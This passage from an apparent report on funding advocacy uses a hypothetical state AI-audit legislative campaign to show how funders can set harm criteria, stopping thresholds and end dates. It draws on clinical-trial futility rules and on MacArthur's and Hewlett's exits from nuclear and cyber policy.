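The same method can test an explanation for a loss. Suppose the legislature spends the last weeks of the session responding to a flood, the bill dies, and the director says the campaign was working until then. If the director is right, committee members should have been warmer towards audits in early 2028 than in January 2027. If the interviews show no such change, the campaign was not winning before the flood.

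None of the tests in the table shows that the state would have had no audit requirement without the campaign. The sponsor may have used the campaign's draft because it was convenient, and might otherwise have written her own. To judge what would have happened without the project (the *counterfactual*), the researcher can look at what the sponsor was planning before she met the staff and at whether similar states without a campaign passed similar laws. The answer will usually be a range, such as "the campaign raised the chance of an audit law by 2 to 15 percentage points," which is imprecise but more informative than the governor's signature alone.

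### When the value of the result is in dispute

People who agree on what happened and who caused it may still disagree about whether it was good. Advocates often accept a weak law as a first step. Teles and Schmitt warn that such a law can convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, exhaust its supporters and mobilise its opponents. But they also note that state welfare reforms in the 1980s and early 1990s emboldened politicians to try larger national changes.

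The 98 lobbying issues weakly support the warning. None of the 13 issues with a modest change after two years had a significant change after four, compared with ten of the 68 with no change after two years. But with only 13 issues, this result would occur about one time in eight even if modest changes had no effect on what came next.

Whether passing a weak law helps or does harm depends on how it affects the chance of passing a strong one later. Suppose the audit campaign's funder values a strong audit law at 10 and a weak one at 3, and thinks the state would have a 40% chance of passing the strong law later if it didn't pass the weak one now. Waiting is then worth 4. Accepting the weak law is worth 3, plus the extra 7 from a strong law multiplied by the chance that one still passes. If the weak law would cut that chance to 20%, accepting it is worth 4.4, and the campaign should take it.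 If the chance would fall to 10%, accepting is worth only 3.7, so the apparent win does harm. The break-even point is about 14%, but nobody will ever observe what the chance actually was after the weak law passed.

The bill's text offers some help, because a law that sets a minimum leaves room for a stronger one. California's SB 53 had no audit requirement, but Illinois still passed a very similar law with one. By contrast, the original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast. A group that wanted federal transparency rules could have celebrated that bill even though it would have ended the audit campaign. In November 2026 one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed a version that would let more protective state laws stand.

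Advocacy can also turn an issue into one party's cause. According to Gage, Public First wants AI safety to be a cause of both parties, but most of the candidates it backed who won in the midterms were Democrats. The populist groups, by contrast, want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry. This is not obviously harmful. Baumgartner and colleagues found that policy was as likely to change on partisan issues as on others, and in a state that one party controls, a partisan fight might even help a bill pass. The harm may come when control changes hands, or in a neighbouring state where the other party governs, and the audit campaign's success criterion covers neither case.

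### Writing a criterion for harm

A criterion for harm is a failure criterion that is met if the campaign makes things worse, and the campaign can attach a tripwire or a kill criterion to it. "The campaign causes a backlash" is too vague to use. Like other criteria, a criterion for harm needs a state, a date and a consequence. It also needs a record of how things stood before the campaign began, and its date should, if possible, fall while the campaign can still act.

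The audit campaign already has one, the kill criterion for a bill that lets a clean audit shield a developer from lawsuits. It could add these:

| Harm | What would count | Date | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law blocks stronger rules. | The bill forbids state agencies to require more of developers than the bill itself does. | Any day before the final vote | Tripwire: the board meets within two days to decide whether to oppose the bill. |
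| Audits become one party's cause. | Two or more minority-party committee members who told the interviewer in January 2027 that they were open to audits now say they oppose them. | 30 June 2027 | Tripwire: the board and funder meet within 14 days to decide whether to change the message, the messengers or the plan. |
| The law takes the pressure off. | The legislature has rejected a stricter audit bill, and its leaders have publicly given the 2028 law as the reason. | 31 December 2030 | The funder records the campaign as having failed on this point, and takes it into account before paying for another. |

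The second row depends on interviews that the campaign must hold before it starts lobbying, because otherwise staff could say that those members had always been hostile. The campaign may also not have caused the hostility, since a party's national leaders may have told its members to oppose AI rules everywhere. That is one reason to make this row a tripwire, and the reviewers could use process-tracing tests to find out which explanation is right.

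Staff who believe in the law may not be able to imagine how it could do harm. The funder could pay an opponent of the campaign, such as a critic of audits or an advocate who wants a federal law first, to draft three criteria for harm. The funder could then choose the ones an outsider could check.

The campaign should also apply the same standard of proof to harm as to success. If its staff plan to take credit for a signed law without proving that they caused it, they cannot dismiss a backlash just because nobody has proved that they caused it.

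## How much a missed target should count

Good campaigns miss targets too, so how much a miss should count against the audit campaign depends on how much more often bad campaigns miss the same target than good ones do. The funder can work this out with fairly simple arithmetic. The campaign numbers below are invented, and a real funder would have to supply its own.

### Three years without a law

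Suppose an audit campaign is either strong, with a 10% chance of winning its law in any given year, or weak, with a 3% chance. The funder at first considers the two equally likely. It keeps renewing the grant, so the campaign can run for longer than two years.

If a strong campaign has a 10% chance of winning a law each year and a weak one has a 3% chance, then about 729 of 1,000 strong campaigns (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) will still have no law after three years, as will about 913 of 1,000 weak ones (1,000 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97). Of these 1,642 campaigns, 44% are strong. A funder who began with a 50% estimate that its campaign was strong should therefore lower that estimate only slightly, to 44%, after three years without a law.

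A rule to stop any campaign that hasn't won a law after three years would end 73% of strong campaigns. Winning a law is so rare that even strong campaigns usually fail to do it.

### One missed milestone

Suppose the funder looks at a milestone instead, such as a legislator's written promise to introduce the bill. Strong campaigns reach it 80% of the time and weak ones 30%. Out of the same 2,000 campaigns, 200 strong ones and 700 weak ones will miss it, so a campaign that misses has a 22% chance of being strong (200 out of 900). Of those 900, 40 strong campaigns and 490 weak ones will also miss a second milestone with the same pass rates, so a campaign that misses both has a less than 8% chance of being strong (40 out of 530).

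A missed milestone multiplies the odds that the campaign is strong by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, while a year without a law multiplies them by 0.9/0.97, or about 0.93. On these numbers, one missed milestone is as much evidence as almost 17 years without a law.

The figure for two misses assumes that they are independent, meaning that for each kind of campaign, missing one milestone doesn't change the chance of missing the other. Real milestones often aren't independent. A campaign that has no sponsor in November may be bound to have no bill in February, and if so, the February miss adds no information and the chance stays at 22%. If a flood closes the legislature and every campaign misses, the funder has learned nothing about its own campaign and should go back to 50%.

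### The stopping threshold

To decide whether 22% is low enough to stop, the funder needs to compare the campaign with the best other use of its money. Let S be the value of spending the remaining money on a strong campaign, W the value of spending it on a weak one, and A the value of the best alternative. If p is the chance that the campaign is strong, continuing is worth pS + (1 − p)W on average. The funder should continue if this is more than A. Solving for the value of p at which the two are equal gives the stopping threshold:

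p* = (A − W)/(S − W)

Money that the funder has already spent doesn't appear in the formula.

If S = 3, W = 0 and A = 1, the threshold is one third. A single missed milestone takes the campaign below that threshold, which justifies stopping. The lack of a law would take about ten years to have the same effect.

The threshold depends heavily on W. Setting W at 0 assumes that a weak campaign's occasional wins are worthless, perhaps because the laws it gets passed lack real audits. If its wins were as good as a strong campaign's, it would be worth about three-tenths as much, because it wins about three-tenths as often, and W would be 0.9. W could also be −1 if a weak campaign did harm, for example by getting a law passed that blocks a better one.

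| Value of a weak campaign (W) | Threshold | Three years without a law (44%) | One missed milestone (22%) | Two missed milestones (under 8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| 0 | 33% | Continue | Stop | Stop |
| −1 | 50% | Stop | Stop | Stop |

In the last row, the campaign starts at the threshold, so the funder has no reason at the outset to prefer it to the alternative. A funder who thinks a bad campaign could do real damage should stop sooner and also ask for better evidence before paying.

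*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a medical version of the same formula, a classic model by Pauker and Kassirer in which a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with S − A and H with A − W gives the funder's formula. According to the paper, clinicians haven't used the model widely because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones they apply. A funder may also find a threshold of 5% implausible, and should then check the values it used in the formula before dismissing the result.

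They also warn against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the value. The funder could make this mistake with S. S is the average value of backing a strong campaign, so it already accounts for how often strong campaigns lose, which is most of the time. Multiplying it by 10% again would make almost any campaign look worth stopping.

### False stops and false continuations

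Any stopping rule will end some projects that should continue and continue some that should end. The table shows how often each mistake happens, using the same pass rates and treating the two milestones as independent.

| Rule | Strong campaigns stopped | Weak campaigns not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after three years without a law | 73% | 9% |
| Stop after missing one milestone | 20% | 30% |
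| Stop after missing either of two milestones | 36% | 9% |
| Stop only after missing both milestones | 4% | 51% |

Stopping after a miss on either of two milestones lets through as few weak campaigns as the three-year rule, with half as many false stops. (The weak campaigns that escape the three-year rule are the lucky ones that won a law.)

With S = 3, W = 0 and A = 1, a false stop loses 2 and a false continuation loses 1. The average loss per campaign is 0.35 for the rule with one milestone, 0.41 for stopping after either of two milestones is missed, and 0.30 for stopping only after both are missed. The most lenient rule therefore does best, although a single miss had seemed enough to justify stopping.

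The threshold applies to a funder who has to decide now. Pauker and Kassirer's model likewise assumes that the doctor has no further tests to order. If another test is coming, continuing also provides information. *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (2009) describes this trade-off between the cost of continuing and the value of what one learns.

A campaign that has just missed its first milestone has a 41% chance of passing the second. If it passes, the chance that it is strong rises to 43% and continuing is worth 1.3. If it misses again, the funder stops and puts whatever money is left into the alternative. Waiting for the second milestone is worthwhile if it uses less than about 21% of the money remaining after the first miss.

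For the audit campaign, this is a close call. If nobody has agreed to sponsor the bill by 1 November 2027, the campaign will have about $1.17 million left, and continuing until 1 February at the usual rate will cost $250,000, or 21% of that money. This is some reason to make the November date a tripwire and the February date a kill criterion. The reviewers could also halve the campaign's spending until February, as long as the remaining staff can still look for a sponsor.

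### When weak campaigns learn to pass

How much a miss should count depends on the gap between the pass rates of strong and weak campaigns, and Goodhart's law gives the funder reason to expect that gap to shrink. Suppose weak campaigns learn to find a friendly legislator who will promise anything, and their pass rate rises from 30% to 70%. Then 200 strong campaigns and 300 weak ones miss the milestone, so a campaign that misses has a 40% chance of being strong. This is above the threshold of one third, so the funder should continue.

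A funder who doesn't notice the change will keep stopping campaigns that miss their targets, and these will increasingly be strong campaigns that were honest about having no sponsor. Meeting the target used to raise the chance that a campaign was strong to 73%, but now raises it only to 53%.

### Futility rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers stop a trial for *futility* when it is unlikely to show that the treatment works, even if it runs to the end. They can measure this by *conditional power*, the probability that the finished trial will give a statistically significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come.

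The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) recommends that researchers decide before a trial starts when they will look at the data and what results would lead them to stop. It also recommends that a committee of outsiders with no conflicts of interest review the interim results and advise on them.

STAMPEDE, a trial of several treatments for prostate cancer, originally planned interim looks after 113, 216 and 334 patients in the control group had relapsed or died, according to *Assessing the impact of efficacy stopping rules on the error rates*. At each look, a treatment as good as the researchers hoped for had a 95% chance of passing. A useless one had a 50% chance at the first look, 25% at the second and 10% at the third. *Celecoxib plus hormone therapy versus hormone therapy alone for hormone-sensitive prostate cancer* explains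 that the researchers deliberately made it hard to drop a treatment that worked.

The early looks were also a kind of milestone. The trial aimed to help patients live longer, but *Flexible trial design in practice* describes how the researchers first judged treatments by how long patients went without a relapse. They assumed that any treatment that extended survival would delay relapse first.

STAMPEDE's easy first hurdle is worth copying. If 95% of strong campaigns and 50% of weak ones pass a milestone, a campaign that misses it has only a 9% chance of being strong, compared with 22% for the harder milestone above. Fewer weak campaigns miss an easy milestone, but the funder can be more confident about stopping a campaign that does.

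The timing of a futility check also matters. Sully, Julious and Nicholl (2014), in *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials*, simulated adding one check to each of 33 British trials. A check after half of the planned patients had joined would have stopped none of the trials. Twenty-three trials recruited at least three-quarters of their planned patients. A check at that point, with a cut-off of 30% conditional power, would have stopped 10 of the 19 that went on to fail and none of the 4 that succeeded. The absence of false stops is encouraging, but it makes the check look safer than it is, because only four trials succeeded and the researchers averaged 50,000 simulations of each trial, which smooths out the bad luck that causes false stops.

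The FDA recommends that futility rules be nonbinding, so that researchers can continue a trial that has met the condition for stopping. The decision may depend on other information, such as safety data, and is "usually not an algorithmic process". In an advocacy project, such a rule would be a tripwire. But the committee that monitors a trial consists of outsiders with no stake in the treatment, so leaving the decision to them is much safer than leaving it to a campaign's director.

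In practice, many trials are looser than the guideline. Walter, Han and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early for reasons of futility*, found that 58% of 52 such trials had not specified any stopping criterion in advance. For 25 of the trials, they could calculate conditional power, which is the chance of a significant final result given the data so far. If later patients continued the trend so far, this chance was below 15% in 23 trials. If later patients responded as each trial's researchers had originally hoped, it was below 15% in only 8 trials and above 50% in 6.

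The audit campaign's director and a sceptic could have the same disagreement in February 2028. The director would apply the original plan's estimates to the remaining steps, while the sceptic would expect those steps to go as badly as the earlier ones. They should decide in December 2026 which assumption the reviewer will use.

Futility rules can also produce a false stop, or something that looks like one. In March 2019, the drug company Biogen ended two trials of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, because a futility analysis predicted that the drug would not work. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that six months later, the company announced that the prediction had been wrong and that patients on the high dose in one of the trials had met its main goal. According to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*, the results would have looked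 favourable if the company had analysed that trial separately, though the other trial still counts as a failure. Ten of the FDA's 11 advisers voted against approving the drug and the other abstained, but the FDA approved it.

People can therefore still argue about whether ending the trials was a mistake, and stopping early left less data to settle the question. A funder with audit campaigns in two states should be careful about judging them together, because the results of a hopeless campaign could mask those of a promising one.

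### What campaigns don't have

STAMPEDE's researchers waited for 113 relapses or deaths before they first judged a treatment. The audit campaign has only one bill in one legislature. Its organizers can write down error rates before they start, but they can't measure them, because nobody has tracked hundreds of strong and weak campaigns as they tried to find a sponsor.

The funder can at least check which guesses affect the decision. With the original pass rates, one miss justifies stopping only if the funder initially put the chance that the campaign was strong below about 64%. Someone who began at 70% would be at 40% after the miss and should continue. Two honest people could therefore reach opposite decisions after the same miss, so the funder should record its starting estimate before the campaign misses any target. This kind of reasoning has some precedent in advocacy. *Process tracing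 and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) applied it to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana, though to assess whether the campaign had contributed to an outcome, not whether to stop it.

Counting rare, very large wins can make the stopping rule too lenient. Suppose the director argues that a good audit law could become the model for the whole country, so S should be 30 instead of 3. If W is 0 and A is 1, the threshold falls to about 3%, and the funder would stop only after the campaign missed three milestones. With a large enough S, the campaign would never have to stop.

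The director may be right about S but hasn't adjusted A. A funder willing to bet on rare, enormous wins could bet on others, perhaps an audit campaign in a larger state. If the best of these is worth 10, the threshold goes back to one third. An enormous possible win is a reason to continue only if the money couldn't buy a similar chance elsewhere.

### Judging the whole portfolio

Some funders, including Coefficient Giving, a large American funder of AI safety work, make many risky bets and judge the results together. In 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving wrote that it was open to supporting work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. Its *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million, one that would certainly prevent 500 deaths and one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The funder considers them equally good, although the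 second would probably achieve nothing.

This approach is compatible with stopping rules. Suppose a funder has 20 campaigns, ten strong and ten weak, with the same values as before (S = 3, W = 0, A = 1). If it continues them all, they are worth 30. If it stops every campaign that misses the milestone, it will on average keep eight strong ones worth 24 and three weak ones worth nothing, and move the money from the other nine to alternatives worth 9, for a total of 33. The funder gains from the rule even though two of the nine campaigns it stops are strong. But if the staff of weak campaigns have learned how to meet the milestone 70% of the time, the same rule yields only 29, which is less than the funder would get by continuing every campaign.

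The US government's energy research agency, ARPA-E, works somewhat like this. Its awards average $2.3 million, close to the audit campaign's budget, and its staff rate each project red, yellow or green every quarter. Red means the project has missed important "go/no-go" milestones. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found that the agency had ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early. After a red quarter, 34% of projects improved to yellow or green by the next. The review argues that discretion can work better than an automatic rule, since two red quarters in a row might only mean that the lead scientist was ill.

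The 34% is hard to interpret, though, because staff added or deleted milestones in at least 45% of projects, and the review could not determine whether this caused the ratings to change. A project can go from red to yellow because it is doing better or because staff made its target easier. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold 'em* that the agency's staff responded more to poor performance than to strong performance, so they were not simply excusing failure.

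### Can a portfolio excuse every failure?

A funder who expects nine grants in ten to fail can describe any failure as one of the nine. Coefficient Giving says it supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, but most of the proposed funding was never authorised. It counts this among the failures to expect when pursuing large wins. That may well be correct, but a funder could explain the failure of badly chosen advocacy in the same way.

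Successes are not conclusive either. Open Philanthropy's examples included the research behind the contraceptive pill and the Green Revolution in farming, but it acknowledged that nobody knew how many projects had failed for each success. *How many hits does hits based giving get*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed studying this question.

Laws are too rare for a funder to test a portfolio quickly by counting the laws it wins. Even if a funder is right that each of its 20 campaigns is as likely to be strong as weak, there is a 26% chance that none of them wins a law in the first year.

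Milestones are a much better test. If strong campaigns reach a milestone 80% of the time and weak ones 30%, the funder should expect about 11 of the 20 campaigns to reach it, or six if all of them are weak. The chance of six or fewer is only about 2% if the funder's belief is right and the campaigns are independent, so six would be good evidence that it had been choosing badly. The funder couldn't explain that result by saying it had always expected most of its campaigns to fail, because it had also expected most of them to reach the milestone. Coefficient Giving staff already forecast grants' odds of success and track those forecasts.

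Insisting on early milestones could also change what a funder supports. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, studied investors who put a little money into more start-ups and abandoned them more readily. Investment shifted towards ideas that could be tested quickly and cheaply, and away from complex technologies whose early tests cost more and revealed less. In AI policy, a funder might shift towards campaigns for bills, where it can see whether a bill has found a sponsor, and away from slower work such as training auditors. It can guard against this by setting later milestones for slow projects, and by deciding their share of its budget before comparing their early results with those of the campaigns.

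## End dates fixed in advance

Kill criteria and milestones work only if somebody checks them and acts on the result. Most projects continue until someone ends them, so a funder who wants to stop has to raise the subject, argue for stopping and disappoint people. Under a sunset rule, a project ends on a set date unless the people who want it to continue make the case for it.

The default matters because funders rarely act to end projects. Even ARPA-E, which rated its projects every quarter, seldom ended one early. A funder who is busy, undecided or reluctant to upset a grantee will keep paying for a project that continues by default, but will stop paying for one that ends on a fixed date unless renewed.

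The strictest version is a *hard end date*, which nobody may extend. Some foundations set one for themselves. *Exit Strategies* (2017), a special issue of The Foundation Review, cites an estimate that 19% of family foundations set up between 2010 and 2014 planned to spend all their money and close, compared with 3% of those set up before 1970. A hard end date is difficult to evade, but it also ends projects that are about to succeed.

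A *renewable term*, like the audit campaign's, lets the funder extend those projects. But renewal can become a habit, which would bring back the old default.

With *closure on victory*, a project ends when it gets what it wanted. A campaign may never win, so it also needs an end date. Closing after a win can also waste a good coalition. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) describes how American groups campaigned together for New START, a treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, and won in 2010. They later supported nuclear talks with Iran using the same campaign structure, which they would have had to rebuild if they had disbanded after winning.

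AI policy funding is too new to have many planned endings to study, but funders in nuclear and cyber policy have closed large programmes and published evaluations of them.

### MacArthur's nuclear programme

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder, had supported work on nuclear security since the 1980s. When Julia Stasch became president in 2014, she inherited 18 programmes and decided to concentrate on a few "Big Bets", according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*. Each was a large, temporary programme meant to achieve major change.

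One of them, Nuclear Challenges, aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. Between October 2014 and June 2020, MacArthur gave 88 organisations 228 grants under it, worth $100.8 million in total.

The programme aimed for a more stable "nuclear regime" (the treaties, policies and norms through which countries manage nuclear risk) by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons material by 2030. According to a footnote in *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), the 2025 date was based on the assumption that if Americans elected a president in 2020 who supported the regime, reaching the goal would take that president's entire term.

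Gienapp and her colleagues worked for ORS Impact, a firm that MacArthur had hired in 2017 to evaluate the programme. They mainly asked whether progress so far gave a "line of sight" to the two goals, meaning a clear likelihood of reaching them. They also asked whether the theory of change was sound and whether opportunities remained in the outside world.

They found that the early steps had worked. Grantees had produced credible policy proposals and kept rival countries' experts and officials talking. The grantees had also contributed to several national decisions, including the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and US funding for research into running naval submarines on fuel unsuitable for weapons.

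But the regime was considerably weaker in 2020 than in 2015. The United States had withdrawn from the Iran nuclear deal and two other agreements. A proposed treaty to end the production of weapons material had stalled, and the evaluators doubted that grantees could revive it. They saw no clear path to the 2025 goal unless outside conditions improved and MacArthur changed its strategy, and no evidence of a path to the 2030 agreement.

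The programme had reached its early milestones and then stalled at the hardest step in its plan. Research and informal talks can give leaders better options, but the evaluators had little reason to think this work would make leaders want to use them.

MacArthur reviewed the programme in late 2020 and told grantees in February 2021 that it would leave the field. Before leaving, it made 52 final "capstone" grants worth about $30 million in total. These paid for new people, research on alternatives to nuclear deterrence, work on the security risks of nuclear power, and support for established organisations. The last projects ended in 2024.

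### MacArthur's reasons and its critics

MacArthur staff members Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater gave the evaluators' finding as their reason, writing in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that they saw no path to the programme's ambitious goals in the time available. John Palfrey, who succeeded Stasch in 2019, told Inside Philanthropy more generally that a foundation that never ends programmes cannot change with the times or support a more diverse set of grantees.

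Several people in the field thought MacArthur had applied the wrong test. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Inside Philanthropy that governments and experts had been working on weapons material since the 1960s, so it could be unrealistic to expect a breakthrough in five to ten years. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon objected to the measure itself, arguing in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that success in this field often means that something doesn't happen, such as a nuclear test or a war.

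Krepon's point has some force, because Gienapp and colleagues described much of the progress as "palliative", meaning that it slowed a decline. If the goal is a stronger regime, slowing a decline counts as failure, even if the decline would have been much worse without the grants. But Krepon also calls every year's bet on preventing nuclear war a success. By that standard, a funder would never have a reason to stop until after a nuclear war. He acknowledges that MacArthur supported his book and his think tank.

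Critics also complained that MacArthur provided too much of the field's money to leave safely. People often put its share at 45%. Longview, a grantmaker that entered the field because MacArthur was leaving, attributes this figure to ORS Impact and also gives a higher one from an index of peace and security grants. Toma (2022), who ran the network of funders that helps compile the data, gives a much lower average in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*.

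| Estimate | MacArthur | All private funders | MacArthur's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORS Impact, cited by Longview | about $36 million | $81 million | 45% |
| Funding index, 2018 | about $28 million | $51.9 million | 54% |
| Toma, yearly average for 2014–2020 | about $15 million | about $47 million | 32% |

MacArthur's own total of $100.8 million averages about $17.5 million a year, close to Toma's figure. The 45% estimate implies about twice as much, so it may describe an exceptional year or cover more than one year. MacArthur probably provided about a third of the money on average and around half in its largest years.

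The loss to the field was smaller than either share suggests. Longview expected to give around $10 million a year, and Toma estimated that the gap after 2023 would be about $5 million a year. But a new funder may not support the same groups, and she noted that some of MacArthur's grantees had few other major funders.

Critics also disliked the timing. In February 2022, a year after MacArthur told its grantees of its plan, Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons. MacArthur was still funding nuclear work then, but it kept to its plan to commit the last of the capstone money by the middle of that year.

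The decision also followed a change in leadership. Palfrey had been president for little more than a year, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme for nearly a decade, left in 2020 to run another nuclear funder. Krepon blamed the foundation's exit on new leaders who preferred other causes, such as homelessness.

A change of leadership doesn't discredit the decision. Bringing in a new decision maker is the best-supported remedy for escalation of commitment, and Palfrey had not chosen this programme. But in the experiments, the new manager had to answer the same question about the same product. A foundation's new president may also have different aims, so an outsider can't easily tell whether he stopped a programme because it was failing or because he wanted the money for something else.

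### Was it a false stop?

MacArthur decided in advance that the programme would be temporary, pursue two goals with dates, and have a review at its midpoint. It does not seem to have decided what would follow if the review went badly. So although the review prompted the decision to leave, MacArthur made that decision at the time rather than following a rule set in advance.

The programme did not end under a sunset rule either. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) notes that the programme closed earlier than originally planned. John Tierney, who ran one of the grantee organisations, told Inside Philanthropy that neither he nor, as far as he knew, anyone else in the field had expected it. Grantees could know that a programme was temporary without knowing when it would end.

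The answer to the line-of-sight question, like the result of a futility check in a clinical trial, depends on what one assumes about the future. If the trend of the previous four years continued, the 2025 goal was out of reach. But MacArthur had chosen that date assuming that a supportive president might win in 2020, and Joe Biden, who favoured arms control, won two months after the evaluators reported and before MacArthur announced its decision.

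Events still went against the programme's goals. By June 2022, Toma saw no prospect of a treaty to follow New START, which was due to expire in February 2026. The 2024 evaluation described the United States as moving away from arms control and towards a nuclear build-up. Ending this strategy therefore looks right, although the people who decided to do so in 2020 should not be credited with foreseeing the invasion.

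Leaving the field altogether is harder to justify from the evaluation. Gienapp and colleagues listed several remaining opportunities, including sustaining the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and reducing Japan's plutonium stocks. MacArthur could have set a more modest goal and continued. The foundation called the evaluation one of several inputs to its review. It said that the evaluators had not set out to assess the wider nuclear field or grantees' work in general, and that reading the findings more broadly would misuse them.

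MacArthur would have had a good reason to leave the field if its money could have done more elsewhere. Palfrey hints at this, but his explanation would justify ending almost any programme. MacArthur also scheduled all four of its Big Bets to close between 2023 and 2026, which suggests that the evaluation affected when the nuclear programme ended more than whether it would. Most plausibly, MacArthur used the review well to stop a strategy that was not going to work, but left the field mainly for other reasons.

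That exit was a false stop if the next $100 million would have achieved more in nuclear security than in whatever MacArthur funded instead. The invasion makes this harder to judge, because it lowered the chance of new treaties but made it more valuable to keep a crisis from escalating. A funder who wanted to prevent a nuclear war would therefore have had more reason to stay in 2022, even though one who was counting treaties would have had more reason to leave.

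The audit campaign's funder can avoid some of this confusion by writing down the consequence of each possible finding. For example, if a review finds that the campaign can't win in this state, the campaign closes, but the funder decides separately whether to keep funding work on audits elsewhere. Other funders are also then less likely to judge the whole idea by one closed campaign.

### Two Hewlett programmes

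The Hewlett Foundation, another large American funder, also left nuclear security. It began its Nuclear Security Initiative in 2008, extended it in 2011 and made its last grants in 2014. The initiative's 128 grants totalled $24.7 million. Hewlett always meant the programme to be temporary, but ORS Impact found that the foundation had not specified at the start when it would leave.

The extension shows how the end date of a renewable term can drift. According to an article by Gienapp, Reisman and colleagues in *Exit Strategies*, an expert who reviewed the programme partway through judged its strategies largely successful and thought it would meet more of its targets with more time. The foundation's board agreed. Conditions then worsened as relations with Russia and China cooled and Congress became more gridlocked. Two of the article's four authors worked for Hewlett and two for its evaluator,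 so their criticism of the foundation is more credible than their praise.

Hewlett set more than 100 targets that might have helped it decide when to stop, but many soon became outdated. It kept pursuing US ratification of a treaty banning nuclear tests after some people in the field thought the chance had gone. Programme officers reviewed grantees' reports and found that over 80% of grants had met their targets. ORS Impact doubted that all the reports were candid, since grantees that admitted missing a target might lose their funding. The programme's goal of making a nuclear disaster discernibly less likely was too broad for Hewlett to tell when the work was finished.

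In 2013, Hewlett decided to close the programme because its priorities had changed and it saw fewer opportunities. It gave grantees a year's notice before the final grants and paid for some of them to strengthen their organisations. Other funders still called the exit abrupt and opaque, and felt Hewlett should have involved them earlier. Hewlett concluded that it should say from the start that an initiative is temporary, and begin planning the exit as early as possible.

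Hewlett's Cyber Initiative ended more smoothly. It ran from 2014 to 2023, made 344 grants and cost $163.6 million in total. It aimed to create a field of experts who understood both technology and policy. Hewlett renewed it in 2017 and closed it on a planned date. Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) reports that staff helped grantees prepare for the "long-planned exit" by building up their organisations and raising money elsewhere.

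Informing Change's interviewees were confident that the new university programmes would survive. The evaluators were less sure about the think tanks, whose future funding was unclear. Universities can probably absorb a new programme more easily because they have students and other income. Some interviewees also suspected that Hewlett's large early grants had deterred other funders, who may have thought that the field didn't need them. Setting an end date many years ahead is of limited help if no other funder is ready to pay when it comes.

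The contrast between the two Hewlett programmes does not prove that the planned end date made the difference. Hewlett spent more than six times as much on cyber policy as on nuclear security. It also funded cyber organisations broadly, without aiming at specific policy outcomes, so it could leave without abandoning an unfinished treaty. The audit campaign is more like the nuclear programme in this respect, because an unfinished law is worth little.

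### What an end date costs

People whose jobs will end on a known date start looking for new ones before it arrives. Some of MacArthur's grantees told the evaluators of its capstone that women and people of colour who had recently entered the nuclear field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur had spent $5.5 million of the capstone on bringing in new people, so its departure may have undone part of that work.

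The people who stay have less time for the work. After Hewlett announced it was leaving nuclear security, its grantees had to put more effort into fundraising, just as the United States and Iran were approaching a nuclear agreement. MacArthur's grantees had three years to prepare, which some appreciated. But only about half of the ten core organisations it supported found any replacement money during the capstone, and most of the ten still worried about how they would keep going.

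Relationships are also harder to replace than grant money, because a new funder may need years to earn a legislator's trust. ORS Impact reports that one of Hewlett's nuclear programme officers knew policymakers whom other foundations did not, and that these contacts helped the whole field. Hewlett's staff also brought rival groups together to plan. When they left, it was unclear who would take over this coordination or continue Hewlett's work with experts in Turkey and Brazil.

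Finally, an opportunity may appear just after the project closes. In January 2029, an accident involving an AI model could make legislators eager for an audit law, a month after the only team that had drafted one disbanded. No choice of date removes this risk, so opponents of an end date can always cite it.

Some disruption is also useful, because an end date gives a struggling group a respectable way to stop. Toma, who once closed an organisation herself, argues that funders can keep favourite groups on "philanthropic life-support" out of ego, inertia or friendship, with enough money to survive but not enough to do well. She thought MacArthur's exit might be the right time for some nuclear groups to merge or close.

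### Choosing the date for the audit campaign

The audit campaign can reduce these drawbacks by choosing its end date carefully. If it ended on 30 June 2028, a month after the session, staff would be applying for jobs while legislators were voting on the bill. The existing date of 31 December gives staff seven months after the session to look for work, see the bill through the governor's decision and hand over what they know.

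The date of the renewal vote matters too. If the funder's board waits until the last week of December, the best staff will already have left, and the board will be renewing a weaker campaign. If it votes in September, staff get three months' notice, but the board won't know who will control the legislature after the November election. The board could vote in mid-November and, if it decides not to renew, pay staff for six weeks beyond the end of December. Six weeks of the campaign's usual spending is about $125,000, and salaries alone would cost less.

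The staff who ran MacArthur's capstone similarly recommended making a concrete plan for the end at the start and telling people about it clearly. For the audit campaign, this means putting the end date in job advertisements, telling the bill's sponsor about it before she commits, and agreeing which organisation will receive the draft text and the notes on each legislator.

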